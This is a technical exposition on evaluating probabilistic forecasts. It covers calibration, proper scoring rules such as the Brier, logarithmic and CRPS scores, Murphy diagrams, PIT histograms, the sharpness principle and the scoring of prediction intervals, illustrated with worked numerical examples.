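Foster and Hart give an example of two calibrated forecasters, here called B and C, whose ranking depends on the score. The example uses only ten events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Number of events | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| B | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| C | 100% | 2 | 2 |

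Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. B's forecasts are always moderately informative, while C is certain and correct about four events and has no idea about the other six.

Foster and Hart's quadratic score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, as Brier's original formula did. A calibrated forecast of p scores 1 − p² − (1 − p)² on average. This is 0.32 for each of B's forecasts. For C it is 0.5 on the six uncertain events and zero on the other four, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 overall, so C does better with the lower score. The usual Brier scores are half as large, 0.16 for B and 0.15 for C.

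The spherical score for a calibrated forecast of p averages 1 − √(p² + (1 − p)²). The totals are:

B: 1 − √0.68 = 0.1754

C: 0.6 × (1 − √0.5) = 0.1757

Now B does better, though only just. Under the logarithmic score C is well ahead, with 0.416 to B's 0.500.

The Murphy curves show where each forecaster has the advantage. With B's forecasts, a user whose threshold t is below 20% pays for precautions against all ten events. Five of the payments are wasted, so the average elementary score is 0.5t. Between 20% and 80%, the user pays only for the five events that B put at 80%. One payment is wasted and one event happens without a precaution, so the average is 0.1t + 0.1(1 − t), or 0.1. Above 80%, the user never pays, and the average is 0.5(1 − t).

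A user of C's forecasts with a threshold below 50% pays for eight events, three of which do not happen, so the average is 0.3t. With a threshold above 50%, the user pays only for the two certain events and misses three others that happen, so the average is 0.3(1 − t).

| Decision threshold | B | C | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 | C |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.09 | C |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.15 | B |
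| 70% | 0.10 | 0.09 | C |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.03 | C |

The curves cross at t = 1/3, where 0.3t = 0.1, and at t = 2/3, where 0.3(1 − t) = 0.1. B is better between these thresholds, and C is better at all others. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and under that weighting C's advantage outside the middle third outweighs B's inside it. The spherical score gives the middle third enough extra weight to put B slightly ahead.

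Neither forecaster's forecasts could be produced by garbling the other's. B is never certain, so no garbling of B's forecasts could identify two events that are sure to happen. To imitate B, someone with C's forecasts could report "80%" for C's certain events and "20%" for C's impossible ones, then toss a coin to choose between those reports for each of the other six. On average, the "80%" group would then contain two certain events and three with an even chance, so only 70% of them would happen.

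C's forecasts also have the larger variance, 0.10 compared with B's 0.09, which is why C has the lower Brier score. This example shows that a larger variance doesn't guarantee dominance.

### What to do when the curves cross

A user who knows what the decision costs can use the diagram to choose a forecast. If a precaution costs 25 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 25%. Mistakes cost an average of 10 per event with B's forecasts and 7.5 with C's, so C is the better choice. If the precaution costs 50, mistakes cost an average of 10 with B and 15 with C, so B is better. A user who knows only that the threshold is below 1/3 can still choose C.

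Someone choosing a forecaster for many users can weight each threshold by how much is at stake there. Any such set of weights defines a proper score. If most users are considering cheap precautions against large losses, this score favours forecasters who separate low risks from very low ones.

The economist Andrew Patton argues that anyone who asks for forecasts should name the exact score in advance. Ehm and colleagues agree that this is essential when forecasters are paid according to their scores, but note that it is often impractical. A national weather service, for example, has many kinds of users, and some don't know their costs or won't disclose them. Ehm and colleagues recommend the diagram for such cases. It shows which users would be better off with which forecaster, although it doesn't rank the forecasters overall when the curves cross.

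Delong and Wüthrich give a weaker criterion for curves that cross only once. Suppose one calibrated forecaster is better at low thresholds and a second is better at high ones. If the second has the larger variance, the second is better under every sufficiently smooth score whose weights never fall as the threshold rises. If the first has the larger variance, the first is better under every sufficiently smooth score whose weights never rise with the threshold.

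Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and the calibrated forecast with the larger variance has the lower squared error. If that forecast is also better at high thresholds, moving weight from low thresholds to high ones can only increase its advantage.

Two forecasters of another ten events, five of which happen, show how this reasoning applies to yes-or-no forecasts:

- D correctly rules out two events with forecasts of 0% and gives the other eight 62.5%.
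- E correctly identifies two events that are sure to happen and gives the other eight 37.5%.

D and E are both calibrated and have the same Brier score, 0.1875. Their curves cross only at a threshold of 50%. D is better below that, for users who want to know when they can safely skip a cheap precaution. E is better above it, for users whose precaution is so expensive that they need to be nearly sure before taking it. Any score therefore favors D if it gives more weight to lower thresholds and E if it gives more weight to higher ones.

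Delong and Wüthrich's theorem applies to forecasts of positive amounts, such as insurance claims, that vary continuously. In one of their examples, two forecasts both average 10, with variances of 335 and 43. The curves cross once, and the more variable forecast is better at high thresholds, so it also has the lower squared error. The Gini score, which they advise against, ranks the two in the opposite order.

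The criterion doesn't settle the choice between B and C, whose curves cross twice. Delong and Wüthrich leave the case of several crossings to future work. The criterion also doesn't cover a score whose weights favour the side where the forecast with the smaller variance is better, so there one has to calculate the two expected scores.

### Forecasts that are not calibrated

The theorems about convex order and knowing more assume that the forecasts are calibrated, and real forecasts often aren't. Patton warned that the ranking of such forecasts can depend on the scoring rule, even when all the rules are suitable for the quantity being forecast. Krüger and Ziegel list his three reasons: the forecasters may have different information, they may use a wrong model, or they may have estimated the model from limited data.

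In the earlier flood example, a wrong model alone was enough to prevent dominance. The overconfident 95/5 forecaster knew far more than the one who always said 50%, but users with some thresholds did better with the 50% forecasts.

Krüger and Ziegel's formula for the elementary score shows how this happens. For uncalibrated probabilities, the average score at threshold t is:

(1 − t)b − average of max(p − t, 0) − average of (f − p), counting only forecasts above t

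As before, f is the frequency of the event among cases with forecast p. Cases with forecasts at or below t count as zero in the last average. More variable forecasts increase the middle term, which lowers the penalty. If the variation reflects false confidence, f is below p for the high forecasts, and the last term offsets some or all of that reduction.

Some uncalibrated forecasts still dominate others. Ehm and colleagues show that one forecast dominates another if it always lies between that forecast and the ideal one, or equals either of them. The 95/5 forecaster therefore dominates someone who has the same information but says 99% and 1%. A calibrated 90/10 forecaster with that information dominates both.

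Krüger and Ziegel prove a similar result for random errors. Suppose two statistical models use the same data, and each model's forecast is the best possible forecast plus an error that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors carry no further information about the outcome, and one model is less likely than the other to have an error above any given size, that model dominates. This could happen when both models fit chance patterns in past data but one does so less. Krüger and Ziegel conclude that dominance may be less demanding than Patton and others had suggested, since it can hold between two very imperfect forecasts.

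Checking for dominance is harder for events with three or more possible outcomes. Ehm and colleagues explain that results from the 1970s appear to rule out a similarly simple family of elementary scores that covers all the proper rules. A single curve for each forecaster would therefore not be enough. Krüger and Ziegel describe dominance between full probability distributions as an open problem.

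## Calibrated probability distributions for a date or a quantity

Comparing stated probabilities with frequencies requires forecasts that recur, but forecasters seldom state the same distribution over dates twice. Evaluators therefore usually reduce each forecast and its outcome to one number that they can compare across cases.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability the forecast gave to the actual value or anything lower. The distribution in the earlier example gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2031 and 90% by the end of 2040. The PIT is 0.5 if the milestone arrives on the last day of 2031 and 0.9 if it arrives on the last day of 2040.

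When outcomes follow the stated distributions, the PIT is below 0.1 in 10% of cases, below 0.2 in 20%, and so on, so a histogram of PIT values is flat. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen explain how to read other shapes. A U-shape means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the distributions were too narrow. A hump means they were too wide, and a slope means they were biased. For example, if milestones keep arriving sooner than forecast, the PIT values pile up near 0. The histogram also shows the coverage of central intervals, since the central 50% interval contains the outcome when the PIT is between 0.25 and 0.75.

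A forecaster with a flat histogram is PIT-calibrated. This is a weaker property than calibration for single probabilities, which is judged separately for each group of cases given the same forecast. The equivalent for distributions, which statisticians call auto-calibration, requires outcomes to follow the stated distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) describes auto-calibration as the strongest notion definable from forecasts and outcomes alone. Machine-learning researchers call the weaker property quantile calibration and the stronger one distribution calibration. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) gives the example of a bell curve with a certain variance. Distribution calibration requires the outcomes that follow this forecast to have that variance too.

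Auto-calibration guarantees a flat histogram, but errors in different cases can also cancel and produce a flat histogram without it. For yes-or-no events, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that the two properties are equivalent, using a version of the PIT with a random element to handle the jump between "no" and "yes". Statisticians have tests of auto-calibration for dates and quantities, but *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that auto-calibration is difficult to assess in practice.

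### Two scores for distributions

The logarithmic score for a distribution is −log f(y), where f(y) is the density, or height, of the stated probability curve at the actual value y. Unlike a probability, a density can be above 1, so the score can be negative. The score also depends on the units. Measuring dates in months instead of years divides every density by 12, which adds log 12, or 2.48, to everyone's score but leaves the differences between forecasters unchanged.

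The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats the distribution as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, one for every date. Write F(x) for the stated probability that the milestone arrives by date x. The score adds up the Brier scores for all these questions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1 if the milestone has arrived by x, or F(x) − 0 if it has not)² dx

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a milestone will arrive at the start of 2030, and it arrives at the start of 2033. The forecaster's probability that the milestone has arrived is wrong by 1 throughout the three years in between and correct at all other times, so the CRPS is 3 years. The CRPS is always in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single date it equals the absolute error.

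Both scores are strictly proper for the distributions in the examples below, but they penalize misses differently. The table gives the penalties for normal distributions (bell curves) with three different standard deviations.

| Distance of outcome from centre | Score | SD 1 year | SD 2 years | SD 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | CRPS | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 2 years | CRPS | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
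| 4 years | CRPS | 3.44 | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| 0 years | Logarithmic | 0.92 | 1.61 | 2.17 |
| 2 years | Logarithmic | 2.92 | 2.11 | 2.33 |
| 4 years | Logarithmic | 8.92 | 3.61 | 2.82 |

For large misses, the CRPS grows roughly linearly with the error, whereas the logarithmic score of a normal distribution grows with the square of the error. If two forecasters both miss by 4 years, the one with a standard deviation of 1 year does slightly worse under the CRPS than the one with a standard deviation of 2 years, and far worse under the logarithmic score. Gneiting and colleagues therefore describe the CRPS as more robust.

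An equivalent formula makes the expected CRPS easy to calculate:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average over such draws. If the forecaster is calibrated, the outcome y behaves like another draw, so the expected score is ½ E|X − X′|. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected scores of a calibrated forecaster are:

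CRPS: σ/√π, or about 0.564σ

Logarithmic score: log σ + 1.419

### A simulation with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show how little a flat PIT histogram reveals. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In a weather forecast, μ would stand for everything that one could know about the present state of the atmosphere. The simulation compared four forecasters:

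- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution, with mean μ and variance 1.
- The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run record and always states a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.
- The unfocused forecaster states an equal mix of two bell curves with variance 1. One is centred on μ, while the other is centred one unit above or below it, at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example from 2001, picks one of three biased students at random. Two of them place the centre half a unit too high or too low, and the third states a variance of 1.69.

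All four histograms were essentially flat. The central 50% intervals contained between 50.1% and 51.3% of the outcomes, and the central 90% intervals between 89.5% and 90.7%. But the widths and scores differed greatly.

| Forecaster | Average width, 50% interval | Average width, 90% interval | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
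| Unfocused | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The ideal and climatological forecasters are both calibrated in the stronger sense. They differ only in what they know, like the two forecasters in the opening example who said "90% or 10%" and "always 50%".

The unfocused forecaster's histogram is flat because errors in opposite directions cancel. The two halves of the forecast have centres one unit apart, and the forecast doesn't show which is the real μ. Since values of μ cluster around 0, the centre nearer 0 is more likely to be real. If the centres are 1.5 and 2.5, the forecast's median is 2, but there is an 88% chance that μ is 1.5, and the outcome falls below 2 about 65% of the time. If the centres are −1.5 and −2.5, the outcome falls below the median only about 35% of the time. A user who looked at either group of forecasts separately would find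 the error, but the histogram combines them.

Hamill's forecaster is only approximately PIT-calibrated. The frequencies differ from the stated probabilities by at most 0.32 percentage points, which is too little to see in a histogram of 10,000 cases.

Another check is marginal calibration, which requires the average of the stated distributions to match the distribution of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster fails because the average of the stated distributions has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. A forecaster who always gets the sign of μ wrong, stating a mean of −μ, passes this check but fails the PIT check. This forecaster's expected logarithmic score is 3.42, about twice the climatological forecaster's.

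Mitchell and Wallis (2011) objected that evaluators of successive forecasts should also check that the PIT values are independent of one another, which would make such examples irrelevant. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, replied that adding this check isn't enough when forecasters can use information beyond the history of the series itself. Forecasts made several steps ahead would generally fail the independence check even if they were ideal, because their periods overlap.

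The usual PIT tests can also miss a pattern within the series. Tsyplakov constructed a series in which each value is a function of the previous one plus a small random error, and the function swings up and down many times. The tests detect no dependence, so a forecaster who states the same wide normal distribution every time passes them. Someone who knew the function could state a much narrower distribution. If its standard deviation were a tenth as large, the expected logarithmic score would fall by log 10, or about 2.3.

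### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues proposed that forecasters maximize the sharpness of their distributions subject to calibration. They conjectured that this goal is equivalent to issuing ideal forecasts, but left open which sense of calibration the claim needs. Gneiting and Katzfuss later added the qualifier "on the basis of the available information set" to the principle in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2014). A climatological forecaster can't become as sharp as one who knows μ without learning more or losing calibration.

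Tsyplakov proved the principle for auto-calibration. As with single probabilities, a calibrated forecaster's expected score is the average entropy of the forecasts. Because the score is proper, no forecaster with the same information can have a lower expected score than the ideal one, so the ideal forecaster is also the sharpest of the calibrated ones. The proof applies only when sharpness is measured by the entropy that belongs to the chosen score, and doesn't cover other measures such as average variance or average interval width.

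The principle fails for PIT calibration. Gneiting and colleagues gave a general counterexample, illustrated here with specific numbers. Suppose half of a group of milestones have arrival years normally distributed around a known centre with a standard deviation of 4 years, and the other half with a standard deviation of 1 year. For the first half, a forecaster states an equal mix of normal distributions with standard deviations of 4 and 2 years, which is too narrow. For the second half, the forecaster states an equal mix with standard deviations of 2 years and 1 year, which is too wide.

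The histogram is exactly flat. If a percentile of the forecast is x years from the centre for the first kind, it is x/2 years from the centre for the second. An outcome with a standard deviation of 1 falls below x/2 as often as one with a standard deviation of 2 falls below x. Across both kinds, outcomes therefore fall below the percentile as often as an equal mix of outcomes with standard deviations of 4 and 2 falls below x, which is the stated probability.

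The stated variances average 6.25, compared with 8.5 for the true distributions, so the forecaster looks sharper than the ideal one. If the forecasts were calibrated, their expected CRPS would be 1.30, against 1.41 for the ideal forecasts, but their real expected CRPS is 1.44. CRPS therefore correctly ranks the ideal forecaster first, while the histogram combined with a measure of sharpness wrongly ranks it second.

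Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, announced a proof that a PIT-calibrated forecaster can't have a smaller average variance than the ideal one. The counterexample contradicts this, and Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, reports that the proof is wrong. One step assumes that every case is equally likely to have produced a given PIT value, but in the counterexample, values near 0 and 1 come mostly from the milestones with a standard deviation of 4 years.

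A limited version does hold for PIT calibration. Gneiting and colleagues proved that a PIT-calibrated forecaster who states the same distribution every time must state a variance at least as large as the average true variance. They did not know whether any other forecaster could be both PIT-calibrated and marginally calibrated and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster.

### Sharpness when calibration is imperfect

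Few real forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so Tsyplakov considered the principle more useful for understanding forecasts than for choosing among them. Pohle shows the difficulty by adding to the simulation a forecaster who sees μ with random noise. This forecaster treats the noisy value as μ and states a variance of 1. The forecasts are as sharp as the ideal ones, but their centres are too far from 0 on average and their variance is too small.

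If the noise has variance v, this forecaster's expected logarithmic score is 1.419 + v/2. The climatological forecaster's is 1.766, so the noisy information helps only if v is below log 2 (about 0.69). At v = 0.5, the noisy forecaster scores 1.67. Moving the centres towards 0 and increasing the variance to 1.33 would make the forecasts calibrated and lower the score to 1.56.

The noisy forecaster's centres have a lower squared error than the climatological forecaster's for any v below 1. So for v between 0.69 and 1, the two criteria give different answers about whether using the noisy information without correction is better than ignoring it. Pohle recommends judging forecasts by calibration error and discrimination together, instead of by sharpness. But discrimination is much harder to estimate for full distributions, because it requires knowing how outcomes are distributed after each kind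 of forecast.

Wind forecasts are a real example of this trade-off. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre on the Oregon–Washington border.

| Method | PIT histogram | Average width, 90% interval (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observed speed, with a spread based on recent errors | Flat | 7.51 | 1.20 |
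| Standard time-series model | Humped | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Model that also uses nearby weather stations | Flat | 5.31 | 0.97 |

The model with nearby stations was the clear choice because it had a flat histogram and the sharpest forecasts. It also had a lower CRPS than the standard model in each of the seven months. The choice between the other two is less obvious. Requiring a flat histogram would keep the simple forecast based on the latest speed and exclude the standard model, even though the standard model had the lower CRPS.

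### Two calibrated forecasts of a milestone year

Which of two perfectly calibrated forecasters is sharper can depend on the score used to compare them. Suppose that A and B each forecast the arrival years of many milestones, all of which have since arrived (milestones that are still open need different treatment). The differences between the arrival years and the dates that the historical record would suggest are normally distributed with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 years).

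Forecaster A always states a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 years. Forecaster B states a standard deviation of 1 year for half the milestones and 3.5 years for the other half. For example, B might know a lot about milestones that depend on projects already under way and little about the rest.

For the forecasts to be calibrated, the variance of their centres and the stated variance must add up to 16. The variance of A's centres is therefore 12. The variance of B's centres is 15 when B's stated standard deviation is 1 year, and 3.75 when it is 3.5 years. The expected scores then depend only on the stated standard deviations.

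| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation (years) | 2 | 2.25 |
| Average logarithm of the standard deviation | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Average variance | 4 | 6.625 |
| Expected CRPS (years) | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Expected logarithmic score | 2.11 | 2.05 |

A has the lower CRPS and B has the lower logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, so neither forecaster dominates the other.

The CRPS depends on the average standard deviation. Compared with A, B's distributions are 1 year narrower for half the milestones and 1.5 years wider for the other half, so B has the worse average CRPS. The logarithmic score depends on the average logarithm of the standard deviation, so ratios matter instead of differences. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 years to 1 lowers the score by log 2, or 0.69, while increasing it from 2 years to 3.5 raises the score by log 1.75, or 0.56, so B has the better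 average logarithmic score.

Average sharpness thus depends on the type of average used. The arithmetic mean of B's standard deviations is 2.25 years, but their geometric mean, √(1 × 3.5), is 1.87 years. A's standard deviation of 2 years lies between them. Both scores would favour B if its larger standard deviation were below 3 years, and they would disagree if it were between 3 and 4 years.

A's advantage over B is larger by average variance than by the CRPS, because squaring gives extra weight to B's wide distributions. The average variance is also the expected squared error of the forecast centres, so someone who uses only the centres and judges them by squared error should choose A. Pal calls average variance a "somewhat arbitrary" measure of sharpness.

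Average interval widths, as in the simulation and the wind study, also favour A here. A's central 90% intervals are 6.6 years wide, and B's average 7.4 years. Gneiting and colleagues warn that the average isn't enough when widths vary a lot, and recommend plotting their whole distribution. For B, the plot would show widths of either 3.3 or 11.5 years. Choosing between A and B still requires deciding how much a narrower forecast for one milestone is worth compared with a wider forecast for another.

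The CRPS suits a user who might have to decide whether to prepare for a milestone by any date, with any ratio of cost to loss, because the Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally. The logarithmic score suits a user who cares about the probability given to the year the milestone arrived. For that purpose, B's precise forecasts for half the milestones more than make up for its vague ones.

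## Scoring a prediction interval

A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can reach 90% coverage by giving the whole range of possible dates nine times in ten and an empty interval the rest of the time. Evaluators therefore usually add average width as a second criterion, but forecasters can exploit that too. The interval score is harder to exploit because it is proper when the forecaster knows which two quantiles to report.

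### Coverage and average width

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors who predict recovery times. Of their patients, 60% recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random three-quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest that they will recover immediately. Both doctors have 60% coverage (for Bob, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average 4. Bob is therefore the better forecaster by coverage and average width, although a quarter of his patients get a worthless answer.

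The trick also works on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on past cases to set the width of new intervals. In a test on artificial data, Min and colleagues replaced about 4% of a method's 80% intervals with single points and widened the others to compensate. The average length fell from 21.9 to 21.3, and coverage rose from 79.2% to 79.9%. To detect such tricks, they propose running a method several times on the same case and measuring how much the interval changes.

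Correct average coverage can also hide large errors for particular groups. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for each individual unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. An evaluator with enough cases can still check coverage in groups chosen beforehand.

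### From two quantiles to one score

The equal-tailed interval, also called the central interval, leaves out the same probability on each side. If α is the total probability left out, its ends are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. For 80% coverage, α is 0.2, so the interval runs from the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

One can score each end separately. For a stated quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the quantile loss is:

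τ(y − q), if y is at or above q

(1 − τ)(q − y), if y is below q

Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome has a chance F(q) of falling below q. Raising q by a small amount h adds (1 − τ)h to the loss if the outcome is below q and saves τh if it is above. The expected change is:

h × [(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q))] = h × [F(q) − τ]

Raising q therefore helps while F(q) is below τ and hurts once F(q) is above it, so the best report is the true quantile.

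Now add the losses for the lower end l, at level α/2, and the upper end u, at level 1 − α/2. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the total is:

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

If the outcome falls below l, the total is:

(1 − α/2)(l − y) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y)

By symmetry, an outcome above u adds y − u in the same way. Multiplying everything by 2/α gives:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

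The distance from the outcome to the interval is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, call this the Winkler interval score, after a 1972 paper by Robert Winkler. The score is proper for the equal-tailed interval because each end appears only in its own quantile loss. It is strictly proper if the distribution has a finite average and only one value for each of the two quantiles.

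For an 80% interval, each year of width adds 1 to the penalty, and each year by which the milestone falls outside the interval adds 10. Moving the upper end slightly later reduces the expected penalty if the milestone has more than a 10% chance of arriving after it.

Suppose that two forecasters give 80% intervals for a milestone that arrives in 2036. The scores are:

2027–2033: 6 + 10 × 3 = 36

2026–2045: 19 + 0 = 19

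The wider interval does better here. If the milestone had arrived in 2030, the narrower one would have done better, scoring 6 against the wider one's 19. For arrivals after 2033, the two forecasters tie if the narrower interval misses by 1.3 years.

### The expected score of a calibrated forecast

For a calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the ends of the interval lie zσ from the centre, where z is 1.645 for 90% coverage. The width is 2zσ. Write φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve at z. The average distance by which the outcome exceeds the upper end, counting hits as zero, is:

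σ[φ(z) − zα/2]

The lower end contributes the same amount. Multiplying both by 2/α and adding the width gives:

expected score = 2zσ + (4/α)φ(z)σ − 2zσ = (4/α)φ(z)σ

With α = 0.1 and φ(1.645) = 0.1031, the expected score is 40 × 0.1031σ, or about 4.13σ. The table gives the figures for other levels, in standard deviations.

| Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected interval score |
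|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.19 | 2.54 |
| 80% | 2.56 | 0.95 | 3.51 |
| 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 95% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |

The same forecaster gets a lower score for 50% intervals than for 90% intervals, so an evaluator should compare scores only at the same level. A correctly centred 90% interval has an expected score of 4.13σ if its width is right, 6.27σ if it is half as wide as it should be, and 6.58σ if it is twice as wide.

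Since the expected score is proportional to σ, the interval score ranks calibrated normal forecasters by their average standard deviation, as the CRPS does. In the milestone example, Forecaster A, whose standard deviation was always 2 years, has an expected score of 8.3 for 90% intervals. Forecaster B, who alternated between 1 year and 3.5 years, has an expected score of 9.3.

The score also penalizes a version of the width trick that involves no randomness. Suppose the dates of half the milestones in a group have a standard deviation of 1 year, and the dates of the other half have a standard deviation of 4 years. An honest forecaster gives the correct 90% interval for each milestone. Another forecaster has the same information but shortens the long intervals and lengthens the short ones to minimize the average width while keeping overall coverage at 90%.

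| | Honest intervals | Adjusted intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, milestones with SD 1 | 90% | 97% |
| Coverage, milestones with SD 4 | 90% | 83% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average width (years) | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Expected interval score | 10.3 | 10.9 |

The adjusted intervals look better by coverage and average width. Rerunning the method would not reveal the problem, because it always gives the same interval for the same case. But the interval score ranks the honest forecaster first. This holds generally because, under a proper score, the true equal-tailed interval is the best report for each milestone, so shifting width between milestones can't improve on it.

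### Which interval to ask for

Many intervals contain 90% of a distribution. Suppose an expert thinks that a milestone has the same chance of arriving in each coming month if it has not arrived yet, with an average wait of ten years. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30 years from now. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 23 years, because the earliest dates are the most likely. The two intervals are the same for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, but forecasts of dates often have a longer tail on the late side.

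Brehmer and Gneiting asked which kinds of interval are elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule makes the true interval the unique best report. The equal-tailed interval is elicitable, and the interval score is one of many suitable rules. The others measure the two quantile losses on a transformed scale. For example, a logarithmic scale for waiting times would make the difference between 1 and 2 years count as much as the difference between 10 and 20.

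They proved that two conditions single out the interval score among these rules, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't depend on the forecast. The score must stay the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount, and it must treat misses on both sides alike. The first condition suits calendar dates, since a three-year miss in the 2030s is as long as one in the 2040s. The logarithmic version fails this condition. The result also holds if the first condition is replaced by a requirement that the score be differentiable and scale with the units, so that switching from years to months multiplies it by 12.

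The modal interval, such as the most likely five-year period, is also elicitable. The evaluator fixes its length, and the forecaster chooses the position most likely to contain the outcome. A penalty of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit is essentially the only strictly proper score for it. Other rules add the interval's size to a fixed penalty for a miss, and these apply to sets of any shape.

The shortest interval is not elicitable for many classes of distributions that matter in practice. Brehmer and Gneiting use an example from Frongillo and Kash to show why. Suppose a milestone is sure to arrive within five years. 90% of the probability is spread evenly over the first year on a fast view, and over the first two years on a slow view. On both views, the other 10% is spread over the last three years.

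The shortest 90% interval is the first year on the fast view and the first two years on the slow view. Someone who is unsure which view is right always needs the first two years, because even if the fast view has a 99% chance of being right, the first year contains only 89.6% of the probability.

No score can always make the true shortest interval the unique best report. Such a score would have to rank the one-year interval higher on the fast view and the two-year interval higher on the slow view. A report's expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores on the two views, so as the weight shifts from fast to slow, the two reports must tie at some mixture. But the two-year interval is the only correct answer for every mixture, so the score would have to rank it strictly higher there too.

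Brehmer and Gneiting extended this result to a broad class of distributions with gaps and to whole-number counts. Whether it holds for distributions that give some probability to every stretch of the scale, including mixtures of bell curves, is still an open question. Asking for any interval with at least 90% probability doesn't work either, because such an interval isn't elicitable for general classes of distributions.

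A survey that asks for "a 90% interval" therefore lets the respondent choose which 90% interval to give. Under the interval score, the expert with the ten-year average wait expects 39.7 for the equal-tailed interval and 43.0 for the shortest one, although both express the same beliefs and have the requested coverage. The survey can avoid this by asking for the dates by which the milestone has a 5% and a 95% chance of having arrived. Scoring the answers raises another problem if the milestone has not yet arrived.

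Even with these instructions, rounding to whole years can leave several correct answers. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a distribution that assigns probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% to the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four intervals qualify as the equal-tailed 80% interval, with coverage ranging from 80% for [1, 2] to 100% for [0, 3]. All four have an expected interval score of 3. A perfect forecaster could therefore fail a test for exactly 80% coverage, but a comparison by interval score would still be valid.

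### The case against interval forecasts

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, argue that the problem of comparing intervals is "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable". They imagine a researcher who has two long series of 90% intervals and the outcomes but doesn't know which quantiles the forecasters used.

If both series have the right coverage and their hits are independent, the usual advice is to prefer the one with the shorter average length. Askanazi and colleagues justify this with a game in which an adversary can impose an unlimited penalty for any shortfall in coverage. But the game does not usefully rank two forecasters who both fall short, and it penalizes excess coverage only through the extra length. Anyone following the advice would also choose Bob over Alice, since his coverage is correct and his hits are independent.

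When coverage is imperfect, the researcher has to decide how much extra length a percentage point of coverage is worth. Askanazi and colleagues want a loss function that makes this trade-off and is lowest for the shortest interval with correct coverage. The researcher must also be able to calculate it without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues show that several popular loss functions fail to meet both requirements.

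The right penalty for lost coverage is hard to set because it depends on the distribution. For a normal distribution, reducing coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the interval by 4%, so the penalty for that percentage point must exceed 4% of the length to deter the reduction. For the expert with the ten-year average wait, the same reduction shortens the shortest interval by 6%. A 5% penalty would deter a forecaster with a normal distribution from reducing coverage, but not the expert.

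The interval score needs no such weight, but it can be better for a longer interval with worse coverage. In their example, the outcome lies between 0 and 1, and low values are the most likely. One forecaster gives the shortest 75% interval, which has length 0.13 and the correct coverage. The other aims for the equal-tailed 75% interval but places both ends too high, so the interval has length 0.19 and only 70% coverage. The first forecaster's expected interval score is 0.29 and the second's is 0.26, which is better because lower scores are better.

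Askanazi and colleagues conclude that evaluators might do better to replace intervals with full distributions, which give more information and have well-understood proper scores.

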